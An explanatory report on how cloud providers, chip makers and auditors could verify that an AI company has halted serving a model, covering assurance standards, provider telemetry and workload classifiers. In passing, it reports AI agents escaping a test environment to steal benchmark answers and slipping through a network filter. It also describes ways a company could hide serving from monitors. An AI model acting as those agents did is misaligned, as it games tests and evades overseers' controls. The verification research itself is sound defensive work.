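# Cloud providers, chip makers and auditors as third-party verifiers of an AI service halt

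## How AI models are served and why a halt needs outside confirmation

In an AI service halt, a company stops using a named model to answer any requests for a stated period. A company might halt a model that turned out to be dangerous after release, or might agree to halt one if its competitors did the same. In a training pause, by contrast, a company stops building or improving a model but can keep selling access to the models it already has. Most current proposals for slowing AI concern development. A service halt raises the narrower problem of who, other than the company, could confirm that the model has stopped answering requests. The candidates are chip makers, cloud providers that rent out computing hardware, and auditors whose competence and impartiality an authorised body has formally recognised.

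### From weights to answers

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Training, which is long and expensive, sets those numbers, and inference is running the finished model to produce answers. To serve a model, a company copies the weights into the memory of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the company spreads each copy over several. It runs many copies at once to keep up with demand.

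A request comes in through an app such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests directly. A server checks the account and passes the text to a copy of the model with spare capacity. The model computes a likely next token, which is a word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete. The answer is returned through the same app or API, and the company usually counts the tokens for billing.

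A company can halt a model at several points in this chain. It can set its servers to refuse requests for the model, which takes little more than a change of settings and is just as easy to undo. It can clear the weights from the accelerators, and would then have to load them again to resume. It can also delete the weights, though an outsider would struggle to confirm that no copy survives elsewhere. Customers can't tell which of these the company has done, because their requests fail in every case.

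### Where the model runs

The machines stand in one of three kinds of place, and who is in a position to notice a halt depends on which.

Google serves its Gemini models from its own data centres, on TPUs it designed. Because Google holds the weights, the chips, the buildings and the records, outsiders can see little of a halt beyond what it chooses to show them.

A company without enough machines of its own rents them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, signed a $10 billion contract for computing power with an AI cloud start-up in August 2026, according to a headline linked from *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Yicai. Under a typical rental, the cloud provider owns the accelerators and keeps them powered and connected, while the tenant loads the weights, handles the requests and bills the users.

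In a model marketplace, the cloud provider also serves the model. Customers of Amazon's marketplace, Bedrock, send their Claude requests to Amazon, which runs the model on its own machines and bills them for it. Anthropic could ask for a halt there, but Amazon would have to carry it out.

One model can reach its users by several of these routes at once, and a halt has to cover all of them. Anthropic faced this problem on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both for every customer (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available. Access began to return on 1 July, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s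 return*, 2026). Anthropic restored it gradually, platform by platform (Kanchwala, *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5*).

That was a real service halt, or close to one. Customers knew the models were unavailable because their requests failed, but they could not tell whether anyone inside Anthropic still used them. As Anthropic described it, the order covered foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it did not appear to stop American staff from using the models.

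### Why a rival's word is not enough

The halting company is the one that says it has stopped serving a model. The relying party is the rival, regulator or government that will act on that claim, and the verifier is the outside body that checks it for the relying party. In June 2026 Anthropic was the halting company and the US government was the relying party. The US government needed a verifier less than most relying parties do, because it had legal power over the company and could punish a breach. A rival has no such power, and a foreign government may have very little.

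Rivals also have good reason to doubt one another. If two companies sell similar models and each would accept a halt only if the other halted too, the one that stops alone loses customers to the other. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem in AI development, where leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary but no single lab could risk slowing down alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.

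Confirmation lets rival companies make a conditional agreement, in which each stays stopped only while it has good evidence that the other has too. A company that cheats then gains only until someone notices. Confirmation alone does not resolve the dilemma, because a company that knew for certain that its rival had stopped could still earn more by carrying on.

Compared with nobody stopping, a rival gains *g* if both companies halt and loses *l* if it halts while the other secretly keeps serving. If the rival puts the probability that the announced halt is real at *p*, joining is worthwhile when *pg* > (1 − *p*)*l*, or *p* > *l*/(*g* + *l*). If the loss were four times the gain, a ratio invented for illustration, the rival would have to be more than 80 per cent sure. A competitor's press release is unlikely to make it that confident. The calculation assumes that the rival cannot profit for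 long by serving while the halting company stays stopped, so the halting company needs evidence about the rival as well.

A halt would put large sums at stake. Anthropic told investors that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, 刘 reported, or about $1.25 billion a week across all its models. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and some OpenAI shareholders were unhappy with the gap. If either company halted its best model, the other would be an obvious alternative for some of its customers.

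A company could claim to have halted a model but keep serving a few large customers under private contracts, or offer the same weights under a different name. It could also keep the model for its own engineers, which brings in no revenue at first but may speed up the next model. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that Claude was writing the large majority of the code merged into its codebase, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A rival that tested the public API every hour might detect the renamed model, but it would miss the private contracts and the internal use.

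### The pauses of 2026

These worries were fairly abstract until July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment. The models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. On 28 July, staff of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. A copy of the signatory list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, and by the next day there were more than 1,200. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed.

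The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option to pause, with support from a third party when the time came, rather than a pause itself. Experts told Nolan that a company that slows down alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that binds every company at the same time and includes a way to verify a slowdown.

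OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped some training for two weeks. In its newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, the company said the pause covered reinforcement learning, which uses feedback to improve a model's behavior, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of that training stayed on hold. Work on customer-facing products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

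Anthropic disclosed its own pause about two weeks later, but accounts of its extent differ. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company had suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments. Most of that training had resumed by the time of the announcement. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes a broader pause of several weeks in "training of unreleased models." A competitor deciding whether to match the pause would want to know which account was right.

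OpenAI paused again on 25 September, after an agent in training got through a gap in its network filter and reached an outside chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that this time the company suspended training and evaluation of its newest models, as well as inference that involved the use of tools. The suspended inference was inside OpenAI's own research pipeline, and ChatGPT and the public API ran as usual. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this a very substantial delay in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

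All of these pauses concerned training and testing, and none withdrew a model from the public.

On the public record, the only evidence for OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses is the companies' own statements. Outsiders did examine the incidents behind the pauses. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic arranged for METR to review Anthropic's incidents. But finding out why a model misbehaved doesn't confirm that a training run has stopped, and neither Mills and Sabin nor Nolan, who compared the two companies' pauses, names anyone who checked that. The Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) likewise attributes the news of Anthropic's November delay to Amodei.

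Internet users whom 刘 cites asked at the time what evidence anyone outside OpenAI could see. One wondered whether "paused for safety" might become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can hardly tell the two apart. Motive matters less for a service halt, because a relying party mostly needs to know whether the model has stopped. OpenAI has made one claim of that kind, and it is harder to check than any of the pauses. After the Hugging Face breach, the company said that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access one of the two models involved, an internal prototype. That model had no customers, so nobody outside the company would see their requests start to fail.

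In mid-September, Amodei argued at length for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wanted this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a more capable swarm of agents with the faults seen in the Hugging Face breach could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries then coordinate on standards and limits, and that governments seek a global arrangement. He conceded that some of the coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government help. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

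Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the proposal. Karpf (2026) was sceptical in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asking whether the industry should police itself at all and pointing out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race it proposed to slow. This argument is about motives and does not show that the proposal is wrong, but a rival would probably make the same argument about any halt Anthropic announced.

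In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But according to Ortutay, he also wants to block "the training or deployment" of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Deployment includes serving a model to customers, so if such a rule applied to a model already on sale, its developer would have to stop serving it, and competitors and foreign governments would want to know that it had. Pachocki, quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), hopes and expects that voluntary slowdowns will "become commonplace" until the industry has shared safety standards.

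Engineers working on verification have mostly had training in mind. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware firm Amodo, which works in the field, lists claims they hope to make provable. One is that a given set of machines is doing only inference and no training. A service halt requires nearly the opposite, since inference has to stop. Another claim, that certain machines are running a specific, approved model, is closer to what a halt requires. But proving this for one set of machines doesn't show what the others are running, and a halted model must be absent from every machine that could serve it.

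## What exactly would be certified

A company that says it has halted a model could mean any of four things. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. The model's public endpoint, the network address to which customers' software sends requests, is off.
2. The company serves no outside customer with the model by any route.
3. The model does not run on any machine on an agreed list.
4. The company does not run the model anywhere.

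Anyone with an account can test the endpoint claim, and a single answer from the model would prove it false. A verifier would send requests from several accounts and countries, at times the company could not predict, and record the refusals. This takes few resources, and it would catch a company that announced a halt and did nothing.

The claim about outside customers also covers private contracts and marketplaces. It is false if even one bank or government agency still gets answers, but not if the company's own staff keep using the model. Outside tests are unlikely to find a single remaining customer, so the verifier needs the company's customer list, its request logs and statements from any cloud provider that sells the model. Billing records are less useful because a company can serve a customer free of charge.

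The claim about listed machines also covers the company's own use of the model. It is false if any accelerator on the list runs the model during the halt, whoever sent the request. The main evidence is the workload log, which records what job ran on which accelerators, when and for whom, together with some check that the log matches what the machines did. If the list leaves out the machines that serve one large customer, the claim can be true while that customer still gets answers, so it is not always stronger than the claim about customers. Its strength depends heavily on who drew up the list.

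The company-wide claim is not limited to a list, so one copy on a rented server abroad would make it false. The verifier needs the same logs as before, plus a compute inventory (a full list of the accelerators the company owns, rents or can otherwise use) and some reason to believe the inventory is complete. Of the four claims, this one is closest to what a rival would want to know.

### Deciding what counts as the model

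All four claims depend on what "the model" means. Auditors can test a definition of this kind against *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for auditors' reports on matters other than past financial information. It requires suitable criteria, the benchmarks against which an auditor measures a claim. Criteria must be relevant, neutral and understandable. They must also be reliable, so that different auditors reach reasonably consistent results, and complete, so that they omit nothing likely to affect the decisions of the report's users. A product name alone is not complete, because the company can sell the same weights under another name.

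If the halted model is defined by its cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights file, the company could train it for one more afternoon and sell the result as a new product without breaking the halt, since changing a single weight changes the hash. A definition by descent would cover the named weights and any weights made from them by further training, compression or merging with another model. To apply this definition, the verifier needs training records that show what each model now on sale started from.

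A definition by descent can cover too much, because if the company built its next flagship model on the old weights, that model has to stop too. The parties could exempt a descendant once its further training has used more than an agreed amount of computing power. Two auditors could apply that rule and get the same answer, although the parties would have to negotiate the amount.

A smaller model trained on the old one's answers is harder to cover. This training, called distillation, can pass on much of a model's ability without copying its weights, so a definition based on descent would miss the smaller model. Extending the halt to every model trained on the old one's answers would go too far, because those answers have spread into web pages and code on which later models train, including competitors' models. The parties could instead cover deliberate distillation, defined as training on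 a collection of the halted model's answers above a stated size. This added wording is needed for answers the company produced before the halt, because producing them during the halt would require running the old model, which would already break the company-wide claim.

Even then, the wording does not settle whether the smaller model continues the old one in any way that matters to the relying party. A government worried about a dangerous ability would want to know whether the smaller model has it. Finding out requires testing the model's abilities, and the agreement then becomes a limit on what any model may do. A competitor worried about lost sales would object to any good substitute, even one unrelated to the halted model.

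If a cloud partner such as Amazon kept selling the model from its own machines under its own contract, the halting company could still truthfully state that it was not running the model anywhere. The halt should therefore cover the company and everyone to whom it has supplied or licensed the weights. The company may be unable to ensure this, because the partner's contract may entitle it to continue. If so, the statement should either name the partner as an exception or come with a separate statement from the partner about its own machines. A rival would learn more from the separate statement.

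A hospital that relies on the model may be unable to switch overnight, so the parties may agree to let it keep using the model. "Emergency" would be a poor criterion for such an exemption, because two auditors could disagree about what counts as one. The IAASB's standard excludes vague descriptions of expectations for a similar reason. A list of named hospitals, each with a daily token limit and an end date, would be better.

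Any exemption makes the evidence harder to gather, though. The weights stay loaded on working machines, so the verifier can no longer just check that they are gone. It has to confirm that each request came from a listed hospital and that nobody else was using the hospital's account. Running the exempt service on a small, separate set of machines would keep this manageable, and the claim about listed machines could then cover all the others. Safety researchers need a similar exemption, because they will probably have to run a halted model to find out why it misbehaved.

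If the weights are public, anyone with enough chips can run the model, and the company cannot recall the copies. A verifier could still certify that the company had stopped running the model, but not that everyone else had. The certificate should also cover paying or asking anyone else to run the model, because otherwise the company could stop its own copies and buy the same answers from someone else. Anyone relying on the certificate is in much the same position if the weights have been stolen, except that the company may not know about the theft.

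### Why absence is harder to prove

A company can prove that a model is running with one example, such as a fresh answer to a question nobody could have prepared for, but to prove that the model is not running, it has to account for every machine that could run it. Even a thorough inspection of the machines on an agreed list gives a verifier no information about machines left off the list. To certify that the model is not running anywhere in the company, the verifier therefore needs a true account of the machines it inspects and separate evidence that the company has no others it could use.

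*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same division for rules on the development and deployment of AI. It separates checking that declared uses of computing power follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. An undeclared use could take place in a hidden data centre, or in a known one if nobody has accounted for part of its work.

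*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) is about slowing AI development. It proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power among uses, and that outside auditors check the reports. The auditors would have to confirm the claimed division on the machines they could see, and then confirm that there were no hidden uses elsewhere.

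Lifland discusses a rule, close to a halt of internal service, that would make a company wait before using a new model internally. To enforce it, auditors would have to check that no internal job ran the restricted model, distinguish internal jobs from customers' jobs, and account for all of the company's computing power. They would also have to check that the company was not doing the same research with publicly sold models, whether its own or another company's.

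A halt is in one respect harder to verify than a limit on training, because running a halted model takes far less computing power than a large training run. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of thousands of chips over several months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method for ruling out large training runs. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier confirms as much of it as possible, and the data centre then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. But a few chips may be enough to run one copy of a halted model for a team of engineers, so the unexplained chip-hours could be too few for a forbidden training run and still be enough to breach a halt.

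The parties would have to decide how much secret use matters. An auditor reports that a statement is correct "in all material respects", which allows for small errors. A rival might not regard one copy of the model serving twenty of the company's best engineers as small. The agreement could set a threshold, such as a number of tokens a day, below which use would not be a breach. A lower threshold would require more complete evidence.

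Scher and Thiergart also write that monitoring every copy of a deployed model is difficult because the verifier has to know about all inference. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights from leaving a data centre and watching that data centre closely, so that the verifier has less need to search every machine for the model. For a service halt, though, the security would have to be in place before the model went on sale. A model already sold through several clouds has copies in several places, and a verifier who arrives on the day of the halt cannot easily establish that no others ever existed.

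People may notice what inspections miss. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies among their methods, and apply them to hidden uses as well as declared ones. They are unsure how well whistleblowing works, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. Secretly training a large model probably takes many people, but keeping one copy of a finished model running could take very few, so whistleblowers are probably less likely to expose a violation of a halt than of a training pause.

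### What kind of report an auditor could give

Auditors offer several kinds of report, which differ in how much checking they involve and in what the auditor concludes. The international standard ISAE 3000 covers two of them. In the United States, accountants follow the AT-C sections, standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The general, examination and review sections are based on ISAE 3000, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Clarified attestation standards issued* (2016).

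The most demanding kind gives reasonable assurance, and American accountants call it an examination. The auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states a positive opinion that the company's statement is correct in all material respects. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026) explains that this is the same level of assurance as in an audit of financial statements. It falls short of certainty for several reasons, according to the IAASB, including that auditors test selectively and that much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

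In a limited assurance engagement, which Americans call a review, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk of error. The auditor concludes only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong. When the statement is that a service has been halted, an auditor who looks in fewer places is less likely to find a hidden copy. Under ISAE 3000, the report has to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a fuller engagement would have given.

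A review is especially weak at establishing that an inventory is complete. The revised review standard that the AICPA proposed in February 2026 would not require the accountant to obtain evidence that the information supplied is accurate and complete, the Journal of Accountancy reports. Asking questions alone would still not be enough, but if a company left one data centre off its list, a review could meet the proposed standard and still miss the omission. The IAASB expressly prohibits an auditor from switching to limited assurance because there is not enough evidence for reasonable assurance.

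In an agreed-upon procedures engagement under the IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020), the auditor carries out checks agreed with whoever commissioned the work and reports the factual results without giving an opinion, so readers draw their own conclusions. A report on a halt might record that the auditor sent 2,000 requests to the public endpoint over ten days and received 2,000 refusals. The auditor must decline if the checks are plainly wrong for the job's stated purpose, so an auditor asked to prove a company-wide halt by testing only the public endpoint should refuse.

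American rules once required the intended readers of such a report to take responsibility for whether the procedures were sufficient. Now only the party that commissions the work has to accept them as appropriate, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020). So a halting company could choose easy checks and publish the results. A careful rival would insist on agreeing to the checks first, which the rules still allow.

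For an ordinary examination or review, the company must make its own statement and have a reasonable basis for it. The Journal of Accountancy's *New possibilities when performing attestation services* (2022) gives the example of an imaginary day-care centre that advertises policies stricter than the law requires. Its managers lack a reasonable basis for stating that they comply with those policies, so their accountant can offer only agreed-upon procedures. An AI company that has lost track of where its engineers keep copies of a model would be in the same position. American accountants can sometimes examine a matter directly, without a statement from the company, but not to check compliance with regulations, so this option could be unavailable if a government had ordered the halt.

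The report must also state the moment or period it covers. Under ISAE 3000, a claim may concern either, and this affects how persuasive the evidence can be. An inspector who finds no trace of the model on Tuesday has no evidence that it is still absent on Wednesday, since the company may be able to reload the weights quickly. To cover a whole period, the auditor needs continuous records and some assurance that nobody altered them. It helps to appoint the auditor before the halt begins, because the auditor cannot later recover logs that nobody kept in the first week.

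The auditor has no duty to check further after the date of the report, so a report on March gives no assurance about April. A rival that will keep its own service halted only while the audited company does the same would need frequent reports.

None of these standards was written for AI halts, so the pairings below are inferences from the general rules.

| Claim | Type of engagement that could fit | Time covered |
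|---|---|---|
| The public endpoint is off | Agreed-upon procedures, with test requests on a schedule the company does not know | The moments of the tests, with some evidence about the gaps between them |
| The company serves no outside customer | Reasonable assurance, based on request logs and partners' statements; limited assurance as a quick interim report | The whole halt |
| The model does not run on listed machines | Reasonable assurance if the logs are trustworthy; agreed-upon procedures for spot checks | The whole halt for logs; single moments for spot checks |
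| The company runs the model nowhere | Reasonable assurance, but only with good evidence that the inventory is complete | The whole halt |

The auditor could split its conclusion on the company-wide claim, because ISAE 3000 permits separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject, at different levels of assurance. It might give reasonable assurance that the model did not run on the listed machines and limited assurance that the list was complete. A rival should then have no more confidence in the company-wide claim than in the completeness of the list.

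If the auditor can't get the evidence it needs, it has to qualify its conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw. A qualified report might confirm the halt "except for" the company's machines in one country. That would be honest, but a rival might reasonably suspect that the model was running there. An auditor can also agree from the start to report on only part of a subject. The IAASB advises an auditor doing this to consider whether the part will meet readers' needs, and whether the company is leaving out something more significant and less favourable.

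A rival deciding whether to join a halt needs to know how likely the halt is to be real, but none of these reports would include that probability. The IAASB notes that the level of assurance an auditor plans to obtain cannot ordinarily be expressed as a number. The rival would have to estimate the probability itself from the auditor's account of which machines it examined and how it looked for others.

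## What a cloud provider can see and certify

A cloud provider collects a lot of information about its customers' machines because it has to bill them, repair faults and keep customers' work separate. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should build on this and give firms that supply computing power four roles in regulating AI. As securers, providers would protect models and confidential data from theft. As record keepers, they would store high-level information on who used how much computing power. As verifiers, they would check who their customers are and whether their work matches what they declared. As enforcers, they would cut off or limit customers who broke the rules.

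The proposal covers deployment as well as training, though its main examples are large training runs. It is harder to apply to a service halt, because a halt concerns a named model and most of a provider's records concern accounts and machines. Heim and colleagues judge that a provider can easily cut off an account, but can't currently cut off one particular model on a customer's machines without looking at the customer's code or data.

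### From the account to the model

Providers hold their customers' names, billing addresses, card details, login times and IP addresses. Customers can fake much of this, and a company that wanted to keep a halted model running could rent machines through a subsidiary or a friendly contractor. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme modelled on banking rules, in which the US government would require providers to verify the identity of anyone buying computing power above a threshold, keep records and report high-risk customers. American cloud providers had no such duty at the time.

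The threshold Heim and colleagues propose is meant to catch the training of the most advanced models, and they leave large-scale inference out of scope. A scheme for checking a halt would need a far lower threshold and have to cover domestic customers too. In early 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign customers of American clouds, but those checks would not reveal an American company renting through an American subsidiary. Heim and colleagues wanted the checks extended to domestic customers, and built their American case study on Executive Order 14110. The government rescinded that order in January 2025 (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*).

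Billing records also show the type and number of accelerators a customer rented and for how many hours. Heim and colleagues consider these figures very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. Multiplying the chips' combined speed by the hours rented gives an upper limit on the computation the customer could have done. This limit helps verify a halt only when it is close to zero. If a company gave back every accelerator it rented, the provider could certify that the account had none, and the model can't have run there under that account. If the company kept forty accelerators for other work, the provider could not rule out that they were running several copies of the model. A long lease makes the bill even less informative, because the company pays for the same hours whether or not it uses the chips.

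Providers also monitor power consumption and the traffic between machines to keep the service healthy. Some record how busy each accelerator's processing cores and memory are. A sharp drop in traffic on the first day of a halt would be some evidence that the model had stopped running. But if the company moved its customers to a newer model on the same machines, traffic might hardly change, and the provider couldn't tell whether the old model was still running.

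Only the code, weights and requests would identify the model directly. By design, providers typically cannot retain or inspect these on rented machines. Heim and colleagues include the specific model a customer has deployed among the things a provider largely cannot verify.

### Who operates the model

A cloud provider can verify a halt more easily in a marketplace, because it runs the model itself. On Bedrock, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps a separate deployment account for each model maker, which the model maker cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic therefore can't inspect Bedrock to confirm that a Claude model has stopped there, and has to rely on AWS. AWS has the weights, so it could state when it removed them, and could compare files to check whether a "new" model was the old one under another name. It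 also bills for each model's use, so it should have a request count.

According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS also keeps prompts and answers for Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them. Claude Opus 4.8 can be used without AWS keeping either. To certify a halt, a marketplace would need to report only the number of requests, so it could do so without disclosing what customers had asked.

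The retention rules can mislead anyone testing a halt from outside. AWS lists the Fable models as unavailable and refuses requests for them unless the customer has agreed to human review. A tester who left the account on its default settings would have every request refused, even while other customers used the model normally. The tester therefore has to set up the account for access to the models and record the reason for each refusal.

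AWS customers can also reach Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, which AWS (2026) announced in May 2026. Anthropic operates this service, which processes data outside AWS's security boundary. AWS checks the customer's identity and handles the billing, and the request may go on to Anthropic's main cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*. A useful certificate would have to name the service it covered, because AWS could truthfully certify that Bedrock had stopped serving Fable 5 while a customer still got answers from the model through Claude Platform on AWS, using the same AWS account.

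On ordinary rented machines, the provider controls only the hardware and the software that divides it among customers. When one company leases a whole cluster, the provider can attribute all the cluster's power use and network traffic to that company. But that company may also install the operating system and schedule the jobs, which leaves the provider with less information from inside the machines. The provider still controls the building, the power supply and the network links to the outside.

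| Arrangement | Public endpoint is off | No outside customer served | Not running on listed machines | Not running anywhere in the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace run by the provider | Yes, for the marketplace's own endpoint | Yes, for sales through that marketplace | Yes, for the provider's serving machines | No |
| Ordinary rented machines | Only by testing it as a customer would | No | Only if the tenant has given the machines back or the provider has shut them down | No |
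| Whole cluster leased to one company | Only by testing it as a customer would | No, though a fall in outgoing traffic is weak evidence | Yes if the cluster is switched off; otherwise only weak evidence | No |

A company that used five cloud providers would need a statement from each, and the company-wide claim would still depend on there being no sixth provider. Heim and colleagues recommend common reporting standards for providers because a developer could otherwise split its work among several of them to escape notice.

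### Recognising the work from outside

Heim and colleagues concluded that a cloud provider could probably distinguish large-scale training from large-scale inference without reading customer data. They expected large training runs to stand out because tens of thousands of accelerators would work at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. In six interviews between October 2023 and February 2024, commercial providers said they often collected this sort of information already.

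The best classifier they cite was 95 per cent accurate, but it was tested on work that researchers had mostly run themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They thought even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They also expected classification to become harder once customers had reason to disguise their work.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a classifier could detect AI training even when it was disguised. They recorded nine readings a second from Nvidia chips, including power draw, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work. Their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to hide training and retrained the classifier to detect them. The hardest disguises were designed with knowledge of an earlier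 version of the classifier. When the classifier had not been trained on a disguise of this kind, it detected 43 to 87 per cent of the disguised training.

Those figures measure how well a monitor finds hidden training. Someone checking a halt is looking for hidden inference, perhaps on a cluster that the company says it uses only for training. The relevant error is therefore labelling other work as training. The classifier did this about 3 per cent of the time when nobody had disguised the work. Rahman and Tajdari had no reason to test work disguised as training, so it is unknown how often such work would fool the classifier.

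Their method also depends on who controls the machine. A tenant on a shared service can't easily tamper with the provider's readings, but whoever runs the whole software stack can forge readings or replay old ones. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes an experiment that avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Five-second recordings were enough to separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were not in the classifier's training data. A provider could use this to recognise inference, but it would need a probe on each accelerator, and the experiment covered only one chip.

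A meter on the whole building would be much cheaper. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to recognise training by the rhythm of its power draw, which rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging data. In simulations, the method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Inference has no such regular rhythm in the paper's model, because the server adds and drops requests all the time. A few copies of a halted model running beside a large training job might therefore leave the job's rhythm intact, and the provider would correctly detect the training but miss the copies.

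Power readings can also limit how much undeclared work took place. In Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, the operator runs its declared work as cheaply as it can and spends the saved energy on hidden work. The number of hidden operations is then at most

[(*a* − *b*)*D* + *E*] / *c*

where *D* is the number of declared operations, *a* and *b* are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of each, *E* is the uncertainty about energy spent on cooling, idling and other overheads, and *c* is the lowest energy cost of a hidden operation. The hidden work must also fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

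On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case bound on hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's full capacity for declared work. The bound can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a less precise number format, which the chip processes faster. A schedule designed to evade the meter hid work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity. With the strongest extra checks, such as the verifier rerunning the declared work under known conditions, the bound fell to 0.059. If that fraction held across 10,000 accelerators, hidden work could still equal the full output of 590 of them. If one copy of the model needs eight accelerators, more than seventy copies could run unnoticed.

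The formula suggests that a halt would be easier to check if the company agreed to leave the machines idle. *D* would then be zero, leaving only the uncertainty about overheads. A provider could therefore say far more about such a cluster than about one the company had turned over to other work.

None of these measurements identifies the model, but network traffic may come closer. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) reports that an observer who saw only the size, direction and timing of encrypted packets could identify which of ten models was answering. The balanced accuracy, which is the average of the rates of correct identification for each model, was 97.7 per cent. Models generate text at different speeds and in different bursts, so a provider could record a model's pattern before the halt and look for it afterwards.

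But the observer already had samples from all ten models and knew that one of them was answering. A company subject to the halt could serve the old model with different software or delay its answers by a fraction of a second, and the saved pattern might no longer match. Traffic at the edge of a cluster also contains no trace of a model whose requests and answers both stay inside it.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a more demanding use of the network, in which taps on every data cable leaving a data centre would compute hashes of all the traffic. An auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. The proposal is general, but it suits a halt quite well because answers to outside customers have to leave the building. A provider that owned the cables could install the taps, though they would again miss work that stayed inside the data centre.

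### When the provider cannot look inside

Cloud companies have spent years making it harder for their own staff to see what customers do. AWS designed Nitro, the system underneath its rented machines, so that its employees cannot log in to a customer's machine or read its memory. This protects customers from dishonest employees, but it also means that a customer who wanted AWS to confirm a halt couldn't give AWS permission to look. The customer would have to extract the evidence and hand it over, and AWS would be passing on the customer's own account.

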